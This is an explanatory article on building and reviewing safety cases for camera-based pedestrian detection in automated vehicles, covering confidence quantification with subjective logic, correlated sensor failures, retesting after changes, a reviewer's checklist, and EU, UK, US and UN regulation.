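They are sceptical of test sets, which tend to share the biases of the training data and may omit rare but critical cases even when they represent ordinary traffic well. Counting the objects a model misses also doesn't explain why it misses them.

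To look for causes, Burton and colleagues examined a network's feature maps, which record where in an image each learned pattern appears. They covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 street images. One feature map responded to the lower body in 85% of cases before the covering and 5% after, so some parts of the network evidently respond to legs. This doesn't prove that the network misses people whose legs are hidden, and in the sample image it still detects a woman with her lower half covered. But the reviewer can use the result to choose what to test next, for instance people behind prams.

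When a developer dismisses a doubt, the reason should stay on record. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form that records the rationale for each defeater, its possible impact and the assumptions behind the judgement. For G4 above, a card might record the concern that software blur is uniform, whereas the camera's blur grows towards the edges of the image. The developer might dismiss this because pedestrians in the lane appear near the centre. If somebody later extends the branch to people waiting at the kerb, a reviewer can see from the card that this reason no longer holds.

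### Putting numbers on confidence

A defeater of this kind either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged, as *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) points out. Some engineers want something more gradual. Subjective logic expresses an opinion about a claim as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures:

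- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The expected success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, usually half.

CUBICS, Herd and colleagues' method, keeps a separate opinion of this kind for each situation in the ODD, such as rain at night. The detector found 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, which gives a belief of 0.21, a disbelief of 0.71 and an uncertainty of 0.08. CUBICS updates the opinions as the car gathers data. If the estimated probability of rain is 80%, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather.

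CUBICS also combines the results for each situation into one figure, weighted by how often each situation occurs. The combined detection rate for people is 65%, the same as without any division into situations, but its uncertainty is 21 times as large. The larger uncertainty reflects how little evidence there was for the rare situations, which the simple average did not show.

This works well for finding gaps in the evidence, but it can mislead when used as proof that a limit holds. If the detector had found all 22 people in the fog, the expected miss rate would be 4.2%, just within the running example's limit of 4.5%, but the 95% upper bound would be 12.7%. The uncertainty also depends only on the number of observations, so it is 0.0003 if a developer enters 7,770 frames of three cane users as separate trials and 0.4 if each person counts as one trial.

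Herd and colleagues also note that their method treats all misses alike, whether near or far, never discounts old data if performance drifts, and does not account for situations that nobody has listed.

Combining confidence over a whole argument is harder still. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tried this on a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse of AI, and found that 95% confidence in the main claim required 99.3% confidence in each of seven components. The same arithmetic applies to a car. Seven components at 99.3% each give about 95% (0.993⁷), whereas seven at 95% each give only 70%. Few people could defend a figure of 99.3% for a judgement such as A3, that the people in the test vary as much as the people on the road.

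*Defeater Cards* adds that developers can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. A sensible safety case uses numbers for things that somebody has counted, such as people missed in each situation, and words to argue about the assumptions. Herd and colleagues describe current industrial practice similarly.

### Evidence from a second sensor

Radar or lidar could close the gap in the branch on blur. If two sensors each miss 10% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 1% of cases. In general, for two sensors with the same miss rate p and a correlation ρ between their misses:

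P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Each sensor misses | Independent | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 53 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |

When failures are rare, even a weak correlation between the two systems' failures removes most of the benefit of redundancy. Heavy rain can cause this correlation, as can a child who appears small in both sensors' data or a lack of wheelchairs in both networks' training data.

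The benefit also depends on what the car does when the sensors disagree. The 1% applies to a car that brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, so it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. SMIRK brakes only if the radar and the camera agree. If each sensor misses 10% of pedestrians, a car that works this way fails to brake for 19% of them, more than with either sensor alone.

Elon Musk wrote on X in August 2025 that lidar and radar reduce safety because a car whose sensors disagree has to choose which one to rely on, and that Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer. He has also often argued that cameras and a neural network should be enough because people drive with eyes and a brain.

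Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, takes the opposite view. When it presented its sixth-generation system in 2024, with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, it stressed the sensors' overlapping views by day and night and in a range of weather. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, goes further, with two separate subsystems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Mobileye argues that validating them takes only about the square root of the usual hours of driving, because each can perceive the surroundings without the other.

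Musk is right that adding a second sensor means deciding which one to trust when they disagree, and that a bad rule for this can make the car less safe. That is a reason to choose a good rule. His argument doesn't address what happens when a camera loses a pedestrian in glare, which is the kind of failure involved in the crashes in NHTSA's Tesla investigation. Mobileye's square-root calculation holds only if the two subsystems fail independently, and the table shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

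The number of sensors is weak evidence for or against a vehicle's safety. In Kidd and Spivey's night tests, the Subaru, which had only cameras, hit the mannequin far less often than the two cars that had both cameras and radar.

A developer who relies on radar in the branch above has to show that it misses at most 1 in 1,500 of the pedestrians the segmenter misses in blurred images. The radar's overall miss rate doesn't show this, so the developer should record radar in every camera test and check, for each group, how often it detected the pedestrians the segmenter missed. Even if the radar misses none of them, the test needs about 4,500 such pedestrians, so much of the evidence for rare groups would still be missing.

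### What to redo after a change

Retraining produces a new network, even if the code and most of the images stay the same. The limits, the ODD and the exposure figures remain valid, but the developer has to repeat every test that involved the old network's output. These include the tests of miss rates for each group and severity, whole approaches, false alarms, compression and calibration, as well as the joint test with the monitor.

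Even if the new network does better on average, the developer should check its results for each group, because it may miss fewer people overall but more children. As in the compression test, the developer should list everyone whom the old network found and the new one misses.

If engineers examine the people a network missed in a test and retrain it to find them, those people become part of the development data, and the next test needs new ones. Repeated testing also makes a pass by chance more likely, even if nobody examines the misses. A network exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test set at 95% confidence. If a developer tries ten such networks on ten independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

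Other changes can invalidate evidence without any retraining:

| Change | What the developer has to repeat |
|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision, to fit the car's chip | All tests of the network, on that chip |
| New camera, lens or image processor | Noise and blur measurements, checks of artificial degradation, and all image tests |
| New encoder or encoder settings | The compression tests |
| New tracker or planner | The derivation of the 14 misses, and the braking tests |
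| New degradation monitor | Its own tests, and the joint test with the segmenter |
| New streets, seasons or speeds | The scope, the exposure figures and everything that depends on them |

A change in numerical precision is easy to overlook because the network seems to be the same. In AMLAS's example, the developer stores the network's values at lower precision for the car's hardware. This can reduce performance, so the developer reruns the verification on that hardware. Paterson and colleagues apply the deployment stage to the first release and every later update.

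### A reviewer's checklist

These faults are common or easy to miss, and a reviewer can find most of them without rerunning any tests.

- **A mean score supports a safety claim.** An mIoU or mAP appears where the claim is about people. Ask how many people the network missed, in which groups.
- **The test degradations were also in the training.** Ask which software added the blur or noise in each set, and for results on a degradation that the network had never seen.
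- **There are no exposure figures.** A miss rate in blur says nothing about crashes until the developer states how often the car approaches pedestrians in blur.
- **The evidence is old.** Compare the version numbers of the network, encoder, camera and monitor in every report with those in the car.
- **The limit changed between requirement and result.** SMIRK's 1% and 3% are an example. Read the two side by side.
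- **The sample size counts frames.** Ask how many different people, wheelchairs and recordings the frames contain.
- **A definition removes people.** "Upright pedestrians" leaves out wheelchair users, and "fully visible" leaves out a child between parked cars.
- **A safety mechanism was tested only for its benefit.** SMIRK's anomaly detector removed false detections and added misses. Ask for both counts for every filter, monitor and tracker.
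- **The parts don't add up.** Multiply and add the bounds from the lowest claims, as in the branch on blur, and compare the result with the claim at the top.

### What regulators require

The European Union approves fully automated vehicles under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The manufacturer must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk, and authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management and test the vehicle. A possible overall target in the regulation is one death per 10 million hours of operation, which at 40 km/h is one per 400 million kilometres. The running example allows four crashes over that distance in a single scenario, so if more than one in four killed the pedestrian, this scenario alone would exceed the target.

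The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the full authorisation scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

The US does not require comparable federal approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and demand recalls afterwards. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless operation.

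A United Nations working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving in January 2026. It requires manufacturers to have a safety case and an audited safety management system. Like the other rules, it sets no permitted miss rate for pedestrians in blurred images, so the developer must propose and justify one.
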